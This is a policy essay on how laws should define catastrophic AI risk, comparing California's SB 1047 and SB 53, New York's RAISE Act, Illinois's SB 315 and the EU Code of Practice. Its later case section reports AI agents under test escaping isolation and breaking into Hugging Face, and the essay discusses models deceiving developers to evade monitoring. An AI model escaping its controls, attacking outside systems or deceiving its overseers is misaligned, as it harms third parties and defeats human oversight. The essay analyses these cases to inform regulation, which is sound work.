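Most of these choices are deliberately cautious, but the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds that match everything we know about ours. They claim the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them, which they call a low bar, and they think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate. With their other cautious numbers, the package would fail the cost-benefit test if the true reduction were below about 0.06 percentage points.

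They also expect spending to reduce the risk far more than Jones does. In his main case, the first $400 billion would lower the risk by about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of what they assume. This difference matters more than any disagreement about the value of life.

The evidence is strongest for pandemics, because estimating their risk doesn't require forecasting an unprecedented event. A pandemic as damaging as COVID-19 happens about once a century, and COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance from 1 percent to 0.8 percent is therefore worth $32 billion a year, and Shulman and Thornley expect the pandemic measures they propose to cost less than that.

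Pandemic measures also make up most of the budget, which allows at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance over the decade. The calculation is therefore a strong case for vaccines and disease monitoring but a weaker one for AI regulation. It also concerns public spending, whereas restricting a developer can mean losing useful products the developer would otherwise have sold, and that loss doesn't appear in a budget.

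### Weitzman's dismal theorem

These calculations assume that the expected loss is finite. Weitzman (2009) proved in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that under some conditions the calculation has no finite answer, a result he called the *dismal theorem*.

Human height has a *thin-tailed* distribution, in which probability falls very quickly as values get more extreme, so architects don't need to design doors for people four metres tall. In a *fat-tailed* distribution, probability falls slowly, and rare extremes can dominate the average.

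Suppose analysts think that losses follow a thin-tailed distribution but have to estimate its spread from limited data. They can't rule out a spread much larger than the data suggest, and allowing for that possibility fattens the tail.

The other half of the argument is that losing a dollar hurts more when people are poorer. In Weitzman's model, as disasters get larger, this harm grows faster than their probability falls. The value today of one extra guaranteed dollar in the future therefore has no upper limit, and no finite amount of data changes that.

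The theorem applies only when nobody knows enough in advance to put a limit on the total damage. It doesn't apply to fire insurance, because an insurer knows that a fire can destroy only what is in the building. Weitzman thought that nobody could set such a limit for climate change.

An analyst can remove the infinity by assuming that consumption never falls below some minimum, but the answer then depends on that minimum. In Weitzman's model, the minimum is 1 percent of current consumption if he values survival at 100 times yearly consumption, and 0.1 percent if he values it at 1,000 times. The analyst has to estimate the probability of losing 99 or 99.9 percent of consumption, and no data exist for that.

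Weitzman admitted he didn't know how much extra caution his theorem called for, and he worried that people who took it too literally might freeze all progress. He listed "runaway computer systems" among other possible catastrophes, although his intuition was that climate change was more serious. He was less worried about asteroids because astronomers know their orbits and how often they have hit Earth. By that reasoning, frontier AI in 2026 is much more like climate change as he described it than like asteroids, since there is little data and no obvious limit to the damage.

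### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, accepts the theorem's mathematics but considers its assumptions very strong, including the assumption that zero consumption is infinitely bad. If deflecting an asteroid cost $10 trillion, a society that followed the theorem would pay it however small the chance of an impact, even one in a number with a million zeros. Real societies accept tiny chances of ruin when removing them is very expensive.

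Using a simplified version of the theorem, Nordhaus shows that it requires strong risk aversion as well as a fat tail. If *k* describes how quickly the probability of a loss falls as the loss grows, and *a* describes how strongly people dislike risk, the theorem applies only when *a* is at least *k* + 1. He estimated *k* from falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and most of his estimates were between about 2.3 and 4.5. If *k* is 3, *a* must be at least 4, which is more risk aversion than economists normally observe.

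This is useful evidence about wars, revolutions and collapses in commodity prices. It is much less useful for AI, because every country in the sample survived and most could trade with countries that were doing better, whereas a worldwide disaster might leave no one to trade with.

Nordhaus's other objection, that the theorem doesn't include any policies, is more helpful to a legislator. If no policy can prevent the worst outcomes, they shouldn't affect the choice between policies. He illustrates a test with the example of building near an earthquake fault. Officials first calculate how far from the fault buildings should be if they plan for an earthquake that happens once in 100 years, then repeat the calculation for one in 1,000 years, one in 10,000 and so on. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis works if the distance levels off, but if it keeps growing, the rare events determine the result.

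The test can give different results for different AI policies. Disasters that people can describe may already justify required testing that costs $2 billion a year, so adding more extreme ones wouldn't change the decision. Whether to halt frontier development might depend almost entirely on the more extreme disasters.

Weitzman had anticipated part of this criticism. He agreed that analysts could remove the infinity but thought they would still be left with a very large number that depended on a cutoff they didn't understand. He is right that ignoring small, uncertain probabilities amounts to guessing that they are zero, but Nordhaus is also right that this doesn't justify spending any amount to reduce them.

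### Sunstein on planning for the worst case

A government could also choose a policy without estimating probabilities. Under the *maximin* rule, it chooses the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. A person who always followed this rule would never cross a road, because crossing carries a small chance of being killed and the rule ignores how small that chance is.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Maximin* (2020), thinks the maximin rule, which is to choose the option with the least bad worst case, is generally a terrible one for regulators. He accepts that they may have good reason to eliminate a worst case, but an expected-loss calculation would often justify doing so anyway, because the outcome is fairly likely or so bad that even a small chance matters. The rule is useful mainly under *Knightian uncertainty*, when people can describe the possible outcomes but can't assign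 probabilities to them. Even then, Sunstein is cautious about applying it if avoiding the worst case would cost a great deal or give up very large benefits, since a new technology may offer a small chance of a miracle as well as a small chance of a disaster.

Jones (2025) shows in a set of slides how much those benefits can matter. He imagines that AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. People with a fairly low aversion to risk would accept a 33 percent chance of extinction in return for the growth. More cautious people would accept 2 percent or less, because extra consumption means little to someone who is already rich. But if AI also halved death rates by curing diseases, even quite cautious people would accept about 25 percent, because they would care about their total risk of dying, whether from cancer or from AI.

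On Sunstein's account, the case for worst-case planning is good when the precaution requires giving up little, as with safety testing, and much weaker when it would mean giving up frontier AI. The rule also doesn't help governments choose between two policies that both have catastrophic worst cases. For example, a country that stops AI development might be safer from its own models but less able to defend itself against someone else's.

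Worst-case planning doesn't require officials to estimate probabilities, but it does require a list of possible outcomes. Carpenter and colleagues think there are catastrophes nobody has imagined yet, and the list can't include those. Officials who exclude scenarios as too far-fetched are still making a rough judgement about probability.

### Fixed limits on tolerable risk

Safety regulators often decide in advance instead how much risk is too much. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people be considered intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. The figure came from the risk that society had been prepared to tolerate around the industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames.

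An operator whose plant poses a risk below the limit must still make that risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means adopting further precautions unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The limit rules out the most dangerous plants, and the rest must pass a cost-benefit test that favours safety.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals for nuclear plants in 1986. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents, and the risk of dying from cancer because of the plant should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes of cancer. In practice, the commission treats these goals as annual risks of about 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000. It also uses a simpler target, which is that each reactor's chance of serious core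 damage should be at most 1 in 10,000 per year.

These are goals for the regulator, not legal limits on operators. Engineers can estimate whether a plant meets them because they know roughly how often pumps, valves and generators fail, and can trace which combinations of failures would damage the core. They can partly check these estimates against experience. If each of the roughly 94 operating American reactors were exactly at the core-damage target, we would expect one such accident in the country about every 106 years.

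### Applying a limit to AI

Regulators could easily write a similar limit for AI, but the two precedents lead to very different numbers. In the worked example, the disaster gives each person a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of death, which is 20 times the American goal for prompt deaths. To meet that goal, the yearly chance of the disaster would have to fall to 1 in 20,000.

There is no official British limit for an accident that kills 3.3 million people. If the tolerable frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit would be 1 in 330 million per year. That is 16,500 times stricter than the figure from the American goal, even though both come from respected safety regulators. A legislature would have to choose one of them or explain why it wanted a different limit.

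A regulator would then need to know whether a model met the limit. Engineers can combine failure rates for pumps and valves to estimate the risk from a whole system, but nobody has comparable rates for the parts of an AI model. Attackers also look for weaknesses the tests missed, and a developer could change a model's tools or give it more computing power after the assessment. Even if each model met the limit, the total risk from dozens of models could be higher, so lawmakers would also have to decide whether the limit applied to a model, a company or the whole industry.

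A limit can still be useful for something smaller that people can measure, like how often a safeguard fails. To be 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, a tester needs about 30,000 independent attempts without a failure, which is feasible with an automated test. The test would catch clearly inadequate safeguards, but it wouldn't prove that the model was safe, since real attackers may try something different.

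A numerical limit on the overall chance of catastrophe is probably better as a target for setting these smaller requirements than as a condition for a licence. If the law made it a condition, developers would have a strong reason to produce estimates just below the limit, and the regulator would have no reliable way to show that those estimates were wrong.

### A trillion-dollar disaster and a fraud problem

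Suppose that AI creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $1 trillion disaster, and also helps criminals to commit $10 billion of fraud every year. The expected cost of the disaster is $1 billion a year, a tenth of the cost of the fraud. **A legislature that cared only about expected loss would deal with the fraud first.**

Counting deaths can make the catastrophe's expected cost higher than the fraud's. At $14.2 million per life, the 3.3 million deaths in the worked example amount to a loss of about $47 trillion, so a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance has an expected cost of $47 billion a year. If the chance is 1 in 5,000, the expected cost falls to $9.4 billion, which is less than the fraud's. An argument for narrow scope based only on the size of the losses therefore depends on a probability that nobody knows well.

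A rule's value also depends on how much of each harm it would prevent. Halving the risk of the $1 trillion disaster is worth $500 million a year, as much as a duty on developers that reduced the fraud by 5 percent. An advocate of narrow scope needs a reason other than expected loss to treat the disaster differently.

Irreversibility is the most obvious reason to act on a small chance of a very large loss. A government can repay victims of fraud and improve its rules next year. In his Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh describes extinction as different in kind from other disasters because there is no recovery afterwards, and so no later generation to repair the damage. That is a powerful reason to act before the evidence is complete, and applies to mass death as well as extinction. It applies less well to a $1 trillion economic loss, which a rich country could recover from. Precautions can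 also be hard to undo. Weitzman makes this point about large investments against climate change that might turn out to be unnecessary.

Risk aversion adds little to the effective cost of a disaster of this size. If people have the level of aversion that Jones and Weitzman both use, and the loss falls evenly on a $31 trillion economy in a single year, risk aversion raises the effective cost of the $1 trillion disaster by only about 3 percent. It doubles the cost of a disaster that destroys half of the economy and multiplies the cost of one that destroys 90 percent by ten. If the loss falls on a few people instead, it hurts them much more, but that is also true of fraud that takes someone's life savings.

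The gap in private incentives grows quickly with the size of the disaster. A developer worth $800 billion could pay for most of a $1 trillion loss, so if courts reliably held it liable, it would have much of the incentive it needs. But it could pay for less than 2 percent of a $47 trillion loss. Competition can weaken its incentives in both cases. These reasons for special treatment are therefore much stronger for a disaster that kills millions than for one that costs $1 trillion and kills nobody, even though many people would call both catastrophic.

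## Writing the legal definition

The case for special rules is strongest for disasters that kill millions, but American laws on frontier AI set far lower thresholds. In California, a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people can count as catastrophic. Other choices in the definition can matter more than the casualty threshold. A legislature has to decide whether to add up harms from separate events, which ways of causing disaster count, how much a model must contribute, what to exclude and which developers to cover.

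### The laws

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest AI models take reasonable care against mass-casualty disasters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law that mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The texts are in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

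New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, she complained that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, which in March 2026 replaced the original text with a version much closer to California's. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Its definition of catastrophic risk is "virtually identical" to those in the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

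The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. The Act defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 adds detail. Developers who don't use it must show in some other way that they comply with the Act, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

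| Choice | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, RAISE as amended, SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of loss | Mass casualties or, for most pathways, at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Significant impact on the EU market, with no figure for deaths or money |
| One event or a total | No general rule; a series of cyberattacks counts together | A single incident | Harm that can spread at scale |
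| Pathways | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes by a model with limited oversight; other grave harms of comparable severity | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks and certain crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model evading control | Act: the broad interests listed above. Code: weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
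| Model's contribution | Causes or materially enables the harm | Materially contributes to it | The risk is specific to highly capable models |
| Main exclusions | Information an ordinary person could find elsewhere | Information already public in similar form; lawful federal activity | Military and national security uses |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Developers of models the Act presumes to be risky, above 10^25 operations |

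The figure 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros, and it counts the calculations that went into training a model.

The three state laws differ more in what they require than in what they cover:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety plans and audits from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
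| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### How large a loss

SB 1047 used the phrase "mass casualties" without defining it, so a court would have had to decide whether 60 deaths were enough. The state laws that followed set a number and count deaths and serious injuries together, so ten deaths and 41 serious injuries would qualify.

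The two halves of the threshold are roughly consistent. The US Department of Transportation uses a value of $14.2 million per life, which puts 51 deaths at about $724 million, not far from the $1 billion for property. Zhang and colleagues define an AI catastrophe on a similar but looser scale, as at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage.

A figure as low as $1 billion in damage makes sense because a developer can't guard against a pathogen that kills a million people while ignoring one that kills 60. The attackers in both cases might ask the model the same questions, and the difference in deaths could depend on the virus, the weather or how quickly doctors notice. A low figure also leaves a developer less room to argue that a dangerous capability falls just short of the definition. The judgment-proof problem doesn't justify a figure this low, since an $800 billion developer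 could easily pay for $1 billion of damage.

That reasoning works less well for financial damage. A software failure that costs $1 billion may have little in common with one that costs $1 trillion. A legislature mainly worried about mass death could raise the dollar threshold substantially without changing the threshold for deaths.

Under SB 53, a fall in the value of shares doesn't count as property damage, so a drop in a developer's share price after bad news can't qualify as a catastrophe under the law. But the exclusion also covers other companies' shares, so an AI-driven market crash that wiped out $1 trillion of their value wouldn't count either.

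### One incident or a running total

All three state laws require the deaths or damage to come from a single incident. Without that limit, small harms could be added together, and a narrow law could come to cover almost any popular product without anyone having argued for the change. For example, if 500 million people used a model and its mistakes cost each of them $3 a year, the annual total would be $1.5 billion.

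The limit's drawback is that it excludes *accumulative risk*, in which many smaller harms add up to a catastrophe, or interact to produce one, without a decisive event. It can also split a deliberate campaign into separate incidents. If a terrorist group released a pathogen in two cities and each release killed 30 people, SB 53 might or might not apply, because it doesn't define "incident" and a court could count the releases as one incident or two.

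SB 1047 partly avoided this problem by counting a "series of cyberattacks" together. A legislature could do the same for other harms by adding up events within a fixed period if they had the same attacker or exploited the same flaw in the same model. That would count the two releases together without adding up the bad advice given to every user.

### Listed pathways

A *listed pathway* is a route to catastrophe named in a law, such as help with a biological weapon. The law applies only to the pathways it lists. Lists give developers something definite to test for, and they address Hochul's complaint about missing specificity. But what the law covers then depends heavily on how each entry is worded.

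SB 53's entry on cyberattacks, for example, covers an attack that a model carries out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". In Dean Ball's scenario, where someone uses a model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion in damage, a person may well be directing the model throughout. If so, the entry would not cover the attack, even though the damage would be 5,000 times the law's property threshold. SB 1047 would have covered it if the attacker had targeted critical infrastructure, because that bill included models that provide "precise instructions" for an attack.

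A court might close part of this gap by deciding that an attacker who only sets the target and lets an agent do the rest isn't meaningfully supervising it. Courts must also interpret the law liberally, and its opening findings mention AI-enabled hacking as a possible catastrophic risk from malicious use. Still, a developer writing a safety plan has to work from the definition, which leaves out a skilled hacker working with a very good AI assistant.

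Other disasters fit none of the entries. Suppose thousands of hospitals use the same model to check drug doses, and after an update it makes a subtle error that kills 200 patients in a night. This would be a mistake, not help with a weapon, a crime or a loss of control. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a related danger. If hundreds of millions of people and organisations use a model, someone who found a way to attack it could cause failures across the economy, even if the model had no special ability to cause catastrophes.

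SB 1047 covered unlisted harms in the last entry of its definition, "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity. Such a catch-all is harder to justify when the penalties are heavy, and SB 1047 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of any critical harm. Developers would have had to guess which unlisted harms a court might later add. The same phrase would be less of a problem in a law that mostly requires disclosure, because a developer would only have to explain how it looked for dangers outside the list and what it found.

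### What the model has to contribute

A model will rarely be the only cause of a disaster, so the law has to say how much of a contribution is enough. The test in SB 53 is whether the developer's model would "materially contribute" to the harm. An earlier version of SB 1047 required that the harm be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model", according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

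The older test requires someone to work out what the attackers could have done without AI. Suppose, for illustration, that a group had an 80 percent chance of making its pathogen without the model and a 90 percent chance with it. If the model corrected a mistake that would have ruined the batch, it plainly contributed, but the attack would not have been significantly more difficult without it. A contribution test covers models whose help was nearly redundant in this way. It is also easier to apply after an attack, because investigators can look at what the model actually did.

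The exclusion for public information removes some of those cases, but small differences in its wording have large effects. SB 1047 excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. SB 53 doesn't mention an ordinary person, so a developer could point to a specialist paper that few people would have found or understood. But SB 53 also requires the public source to contain the information "in a substantially similar form". A model that combined 50 scattered papers into one working protocol would give the user something that no public source contained.

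SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 about comparisons with other AI models. Under SB 1047, a developer could have excused its model's answer by pointing to the same answer from a smaller model that the bill didn't cover. SB 53 accepts only sources "other than a foundation model", a term that covers general-purpose models of any size. Without this rule, a chatbot's dangerous answer would no longer count as harmful under the law once another chatbot had given the same answer.

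SB 53 also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so it would not cover a lawful military use of a frontier model, however dangerous.

### Newsom's veto

The most prominent objection to SB 1047 was about which models it covered. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions, handled sensitive data or operated in a high-risk setting, while applying strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He wanted rules that were based on evidence about how AI was developing and could keep pace with it.

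Newsom agreed with the bill's author that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with people who thought the state had no role in national security risks.

SB 53 addresses his concern about evidence better than his other concerns. It draws on a report on frontier AI policy prepared for the governor, and the state's technology department must recommend updates to the main definitions every year. But it still covers only models above 10^26 operations, regardless of what customers use them for. The legislature concedes in the text that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that another law may then be necessary.

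The biggest change from SB 1047 to SB 53 was in the duties they imposed. SB 1047 would have required yearly audits and the ability to shut a model down, and it would have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models. SB 53 does none of this. Newsom signed SB 53, with its lighter duties, even though its coverage was much the same, so the duties probably mattered more to him than he suggested in his veto message.

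### Covering models or companies

Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan share some of Newsom's doubts about covering models based on their computing power, but they propose a different solution. They would cover the companies at the frontier, whichever models those companies are working on.

No research had shown that models trained with more than 10^26 operations were especially likely to cause a catastrophe. The number was a rough way to identify the generation of models after GPT-4. It began to look unreliable almost immediately, as OpenAI released its o1 models in late 2024. These models perform better when they have more time to think about a question. The smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the threshold, yet it outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A law that counts only the computing power used in training doesn't account for how much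 a model uses afterwards.

Even the computing power used in training is hard to define. If a developer uses one model to write practice problems for another, it's unclear whether the computing power spent on those problems should count, and the same is true of a training run that fails halfway and has to restart. If a model keeps learning after release, its training may never end. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such questions can be answered, but they worry that states will answer them differently and that developers will choose whichever answer keeps a model just below the threshold.

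A law could instead apply to any model that shows dangerous abilities. But then a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for them, an incentive that would be especially harmful while governments still rely on developers for most of what they know about the risks.

Some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign spy steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also have two models that aren't very alarming separately but could be together, such as a skilled autonomous agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has it.

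Their sample law would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They compare this to financial regulation, where a change in a bank's practices can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drug regulation, by contrast, can focus on the product because a pill doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

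Spending is also easier for a generalist regulator to check than the number of operations used in training. Companies could try to split their spending between subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one. SB 53, for example, combines the revenue of companies under common control. Regulators would also have only a handful of frontier developers to watch.

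The harder objection is that dangerous capabilities spread. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a rule for the biggest companies may not be enough once firms far behind the frontier can build models that help with biological weapons, and they admit they have no very good answer to this. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation, so Ball and Ramakrishnan favour investing heavily in defences.

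If Ball is right that an expensive capability becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly a year, something that costs $1 billion to develop today will cost about $10 million in two years. Newsom's concern about small models therefore applies to a spending threshold at least as much as to a computing one. A regulator can use either kind of threshold to identify where new dangers will probably appear first, but not to contain them after that.

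The state laws combine the two approaches. SB 53 covers any developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, but most of the duties apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. New York originally used computing to define large developers and switched to revenue in the amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. A covered large developer's safety plan has to address practices across the whole company, including how it governs itself, protects its models from theft and uses them internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan considered such a mixture a sensible intermediate step.

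But revenue is probably a worse test than spending. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell could build the most dangerous model in the world and still not count as a large developer. It would have to report critical incidents and publish basic facts about a model when it releases one, but it would not have to write a safety plan.

A third option is to base coverage on how people use a system, as Newsom also suggested. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that deception and loss of control can arise during training, before anyone uses the model, and that users can't detect or fix them. They also expect such rules to reach too far. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected decisions about things like jobs and loans. By their reading, a small business might have had to write both before advertising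 a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the post. That is a fair criticism of the bill's wording, but it doesn't show that every rule about use would have the same flaw, and they accept that some such rules may be justified.

### How the European list became shorter

The EU began with a broad definition and left the list of specific risks to the code. The first draft of the code, in November 2024, listed six: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, the use of models to automate AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, developers had to assess only four. Discrimination had moved to a second list of risks they could choose to consider.

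Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected, as did civil society groups. The parliamentarians told the European Commission that a code of practice shouldn't narrow a law that elected legislators had agreed on. The Act's text supported them, since its definition of systemic risk includes fundamental rights and one of its recitals gives harmful bias and discrimination as an example. Nevertheless, the final code kept the four mandatory risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers still have to look for other systemic risks, but they have much more freedom to decide what those are.

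If a legislature passes a broad statute with a short list attached, whoever writes the list will largely decide what the law covers, because developers, auditors and regulators will spend their time on what is compulsory. Putting the list in a code has a practical advantage, since experts can revise a code faster than a parliament can amend a law. The next version could add a pathway that nobody had thought of in 2025, but it could also remove an existing one.

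Unlike the American laws, the code also requires developers to define levels of risk for their models, including at least one level that no current model has reached, and to estimate when they might build a model that exceeds the highest. If these estimates are accurate, they give the authorities some time to prepare.

### Four cases

| Case | Catastrophic under SB 53? | Reportable under SB 53? | Under the EU texts |
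|---|---|---|---|
| A model helps someone release a pathogen that kills 60 people | Yes, if the help was at expert level and not already public | Yes | A mandatory risk in the code |
| 100,000 separate frauds cost $2 billion | Probably not | Probably not | Possibly harmful manipulation |
| Discriminatory hiring across an economy | No | No | Within the Act's definition, but not a mandatory risk in the code |
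| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | The damage did not reach the threshold | Doubtful | Probably a serious cybersecurity breach, if the duty covers models in testing |

**The pathogen.** Legislators wrote all these laws with this case in mind. The sixty deaths exceed the limit and come from one release, and help with a biological weapon is a listed pathway. The developer would have 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. That discovery might come months after the outbreak, because somebody first has to find out which model the attacker used.

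Under SB 53, the developer could be fined up to $1 million for failing to report the deaths or for ignoring its own safety plan, but the families would have to rely on ordinary liability law for compensation. The law is more useful before anyone dies, because it requires a large developer to describe how it tests for this danger without waiting to see whether 40 or 60 people will die.

After an attack, though, the difference between 40 and 60 deaths matters. If 40 people died and nobody else was seriously injured, SB 53 most naturally reads as requiring no report from the developer, even though a model had helped make a working biological weapon. Under the EU's AI Act, a single death is enough to make an incident serious.

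The frauds average $20,000 each, and together they cost twice SB 53's property threshold. If thousands of criminals each used a model to write convincing messages, the frauds would still fall outside the law's definition, both because there would be no single incident and because people would be supervising the model.

The case would be different if one autonomous agent ran the entire scheme, because theft by false pretence is a listed crime and a prosecutor could argue that one continuous operation was one incident. Whether the law applied could therefore depend on how many criminals were involved, even if the same victims lost the same money. The autonomous version would have been an easier case under SB 1047, because the bill's $500 million threshold for such crimes wasn't tied to a single incident.

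In Europe, the frauds might count as harmful manipulation, and the Act's definition has no single-incident rule that would prevent counting them together. But it's uncertain whether the code's category of manipulation covers ordinary fraud, even on this scale.

SB 53 excludes discriminatory hiring for several reasons. Nobody dies, a job that someone never got isn't normally their property, no single incident occurs, and discrimination isn't among the pathways the law lists. SB 53 still wouldn't apply if biased models cost women $500 billion in wages.

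The EU's definition of systemic risk is wide enough to include discrimination in hiring, because discrimination harms fundamental rights and a widely used model could spread it at scale. The developer would have to decide whether it was a systemic risk for its own model. The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems apply to the hiring software itself. Whether frontier developers should have their own duties to address such discrimination is a policy question that the wording of a definition cannot settle.

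In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other and the outside world. Hundreds of them helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody reported deaths or injuries, or damage anywhere near $1 billion, so the incident didn't meet the catastrophic threshold. But it resembled two of the pathways in SB 53, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without a person directing them and appear to have escaped their developer's control.

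SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force at the time. It requires a report of any *critical safety incident*, which can mean four things:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
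4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The first and third don't apply because nobody was hurt. The second probably doesn't either, because the more natural reading is that the catastrophe has to happen. A lawyer could still argue that any harm from a potentially catastrophic risk is enough.

The remaining possible ground for requiring a report is deception. The law makes an exception for tests designed to elicit deceptive behaviour, but this was a test of hacking, so the exception may not apply. The answer would then depend on whether the agents had actively deceived OpenAI or had only got past its barriers. If they had only got past the barriers, SB 53 did not require an incident report for what may be the clearest warning so far that AI agents can attack an outside company by themselves.

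The public may not find out how OpenAI interpreted this duty. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027. The break-in could also have appeared in the regular summaries that large developers send the state about risks from using their models internally, but those are confidential too.

The European code comes closer to covering the incident. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, according to Zhang and colleagues. The break-in looks like a serious breach. But the Act's duties concern models on the European market, so it's less clear that a developer would have to report what an unreleased model did during a test.

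### Reporting incidents before they become disasters

The vetoed SB 1047 defined a reportable incident more broadly. An incident only had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm, through events such as a model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft of its weights or a critical failure of the developer's controls. There is a strong case that the Hugging Face break-in would have qualified. New York's original act also required only evidence of an increased risk, according to the New York State Senate's text.

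California's legislators moved away from that approach while writing SB 53. A California State Assembly analysis lists an amendment that limited some kinds of critical safety incident to "those that actually result in harm". New York then adopted a definition close to California's, and so did Illinois. The engrossed version of Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same four kinds of incident.

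The consequences are strangest for theft. If a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model, SB 53 would not require an incident report until the theft led to a death or injury, unless another type of incident had also happened. By then the state could do very little about the theft. The law's whistleblower section is slightly wider, because it also covers thefts of weights that result in property loss.

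One can reasonably argue for requiring reports only after harm occurs. Nobody can measure whether an incident has made a catastrophe more likely, so a cautious developer might report every minor fault while a careless one reported nothing, and the agency would learn more about the cautious one. A vague duty is also hard to enforce.

But legislators can be specific without waiting for deaths. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers could regularly disclose whether they have found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of their models, even if these have done no harm. A law could also require a report of easily recognised events, such as a model entering an outside computer system without permission or its weights leaving the developer's control. A developer can tell that either has happened without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Under such a law, OpenAI would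 have had to report the break-in as soon as it understood what its agents had done.

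## Deciding whether broad social harms should be left out

SB 53 doesn't apply to discriminatory hiring, however much it harms rejected applicants. That follows from the law's wording, which can't show whether the legislature was right. In September 2025, Dean Ball told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that government is best placed to deal with catastrophic risks, or at least tail risks, because markets, insurance and liability won't deal with them efficiently. This is a reason to cover catastrophes, but a legislature needs further arguments to leave out everything else, and four of them deserve a serious answer.

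### Whether existing law already reaches ordinary harms

An employer who discriminates breaks civil rights law whether or not software is involved, and fraud is a crime even if the criminal clones a voice. A frontier law that repeated these duties would give companies more paperwork and perhaps different instructions from two agencies. Courts can also extend old laws to new products. In 2024, a federal judge in California let a job applicant sue Workday, which makes software that screens applications, on the theory that the company had acted as an agent of the employers. Ball likes liability partly because courts can respond to harms that no legislator predicted.

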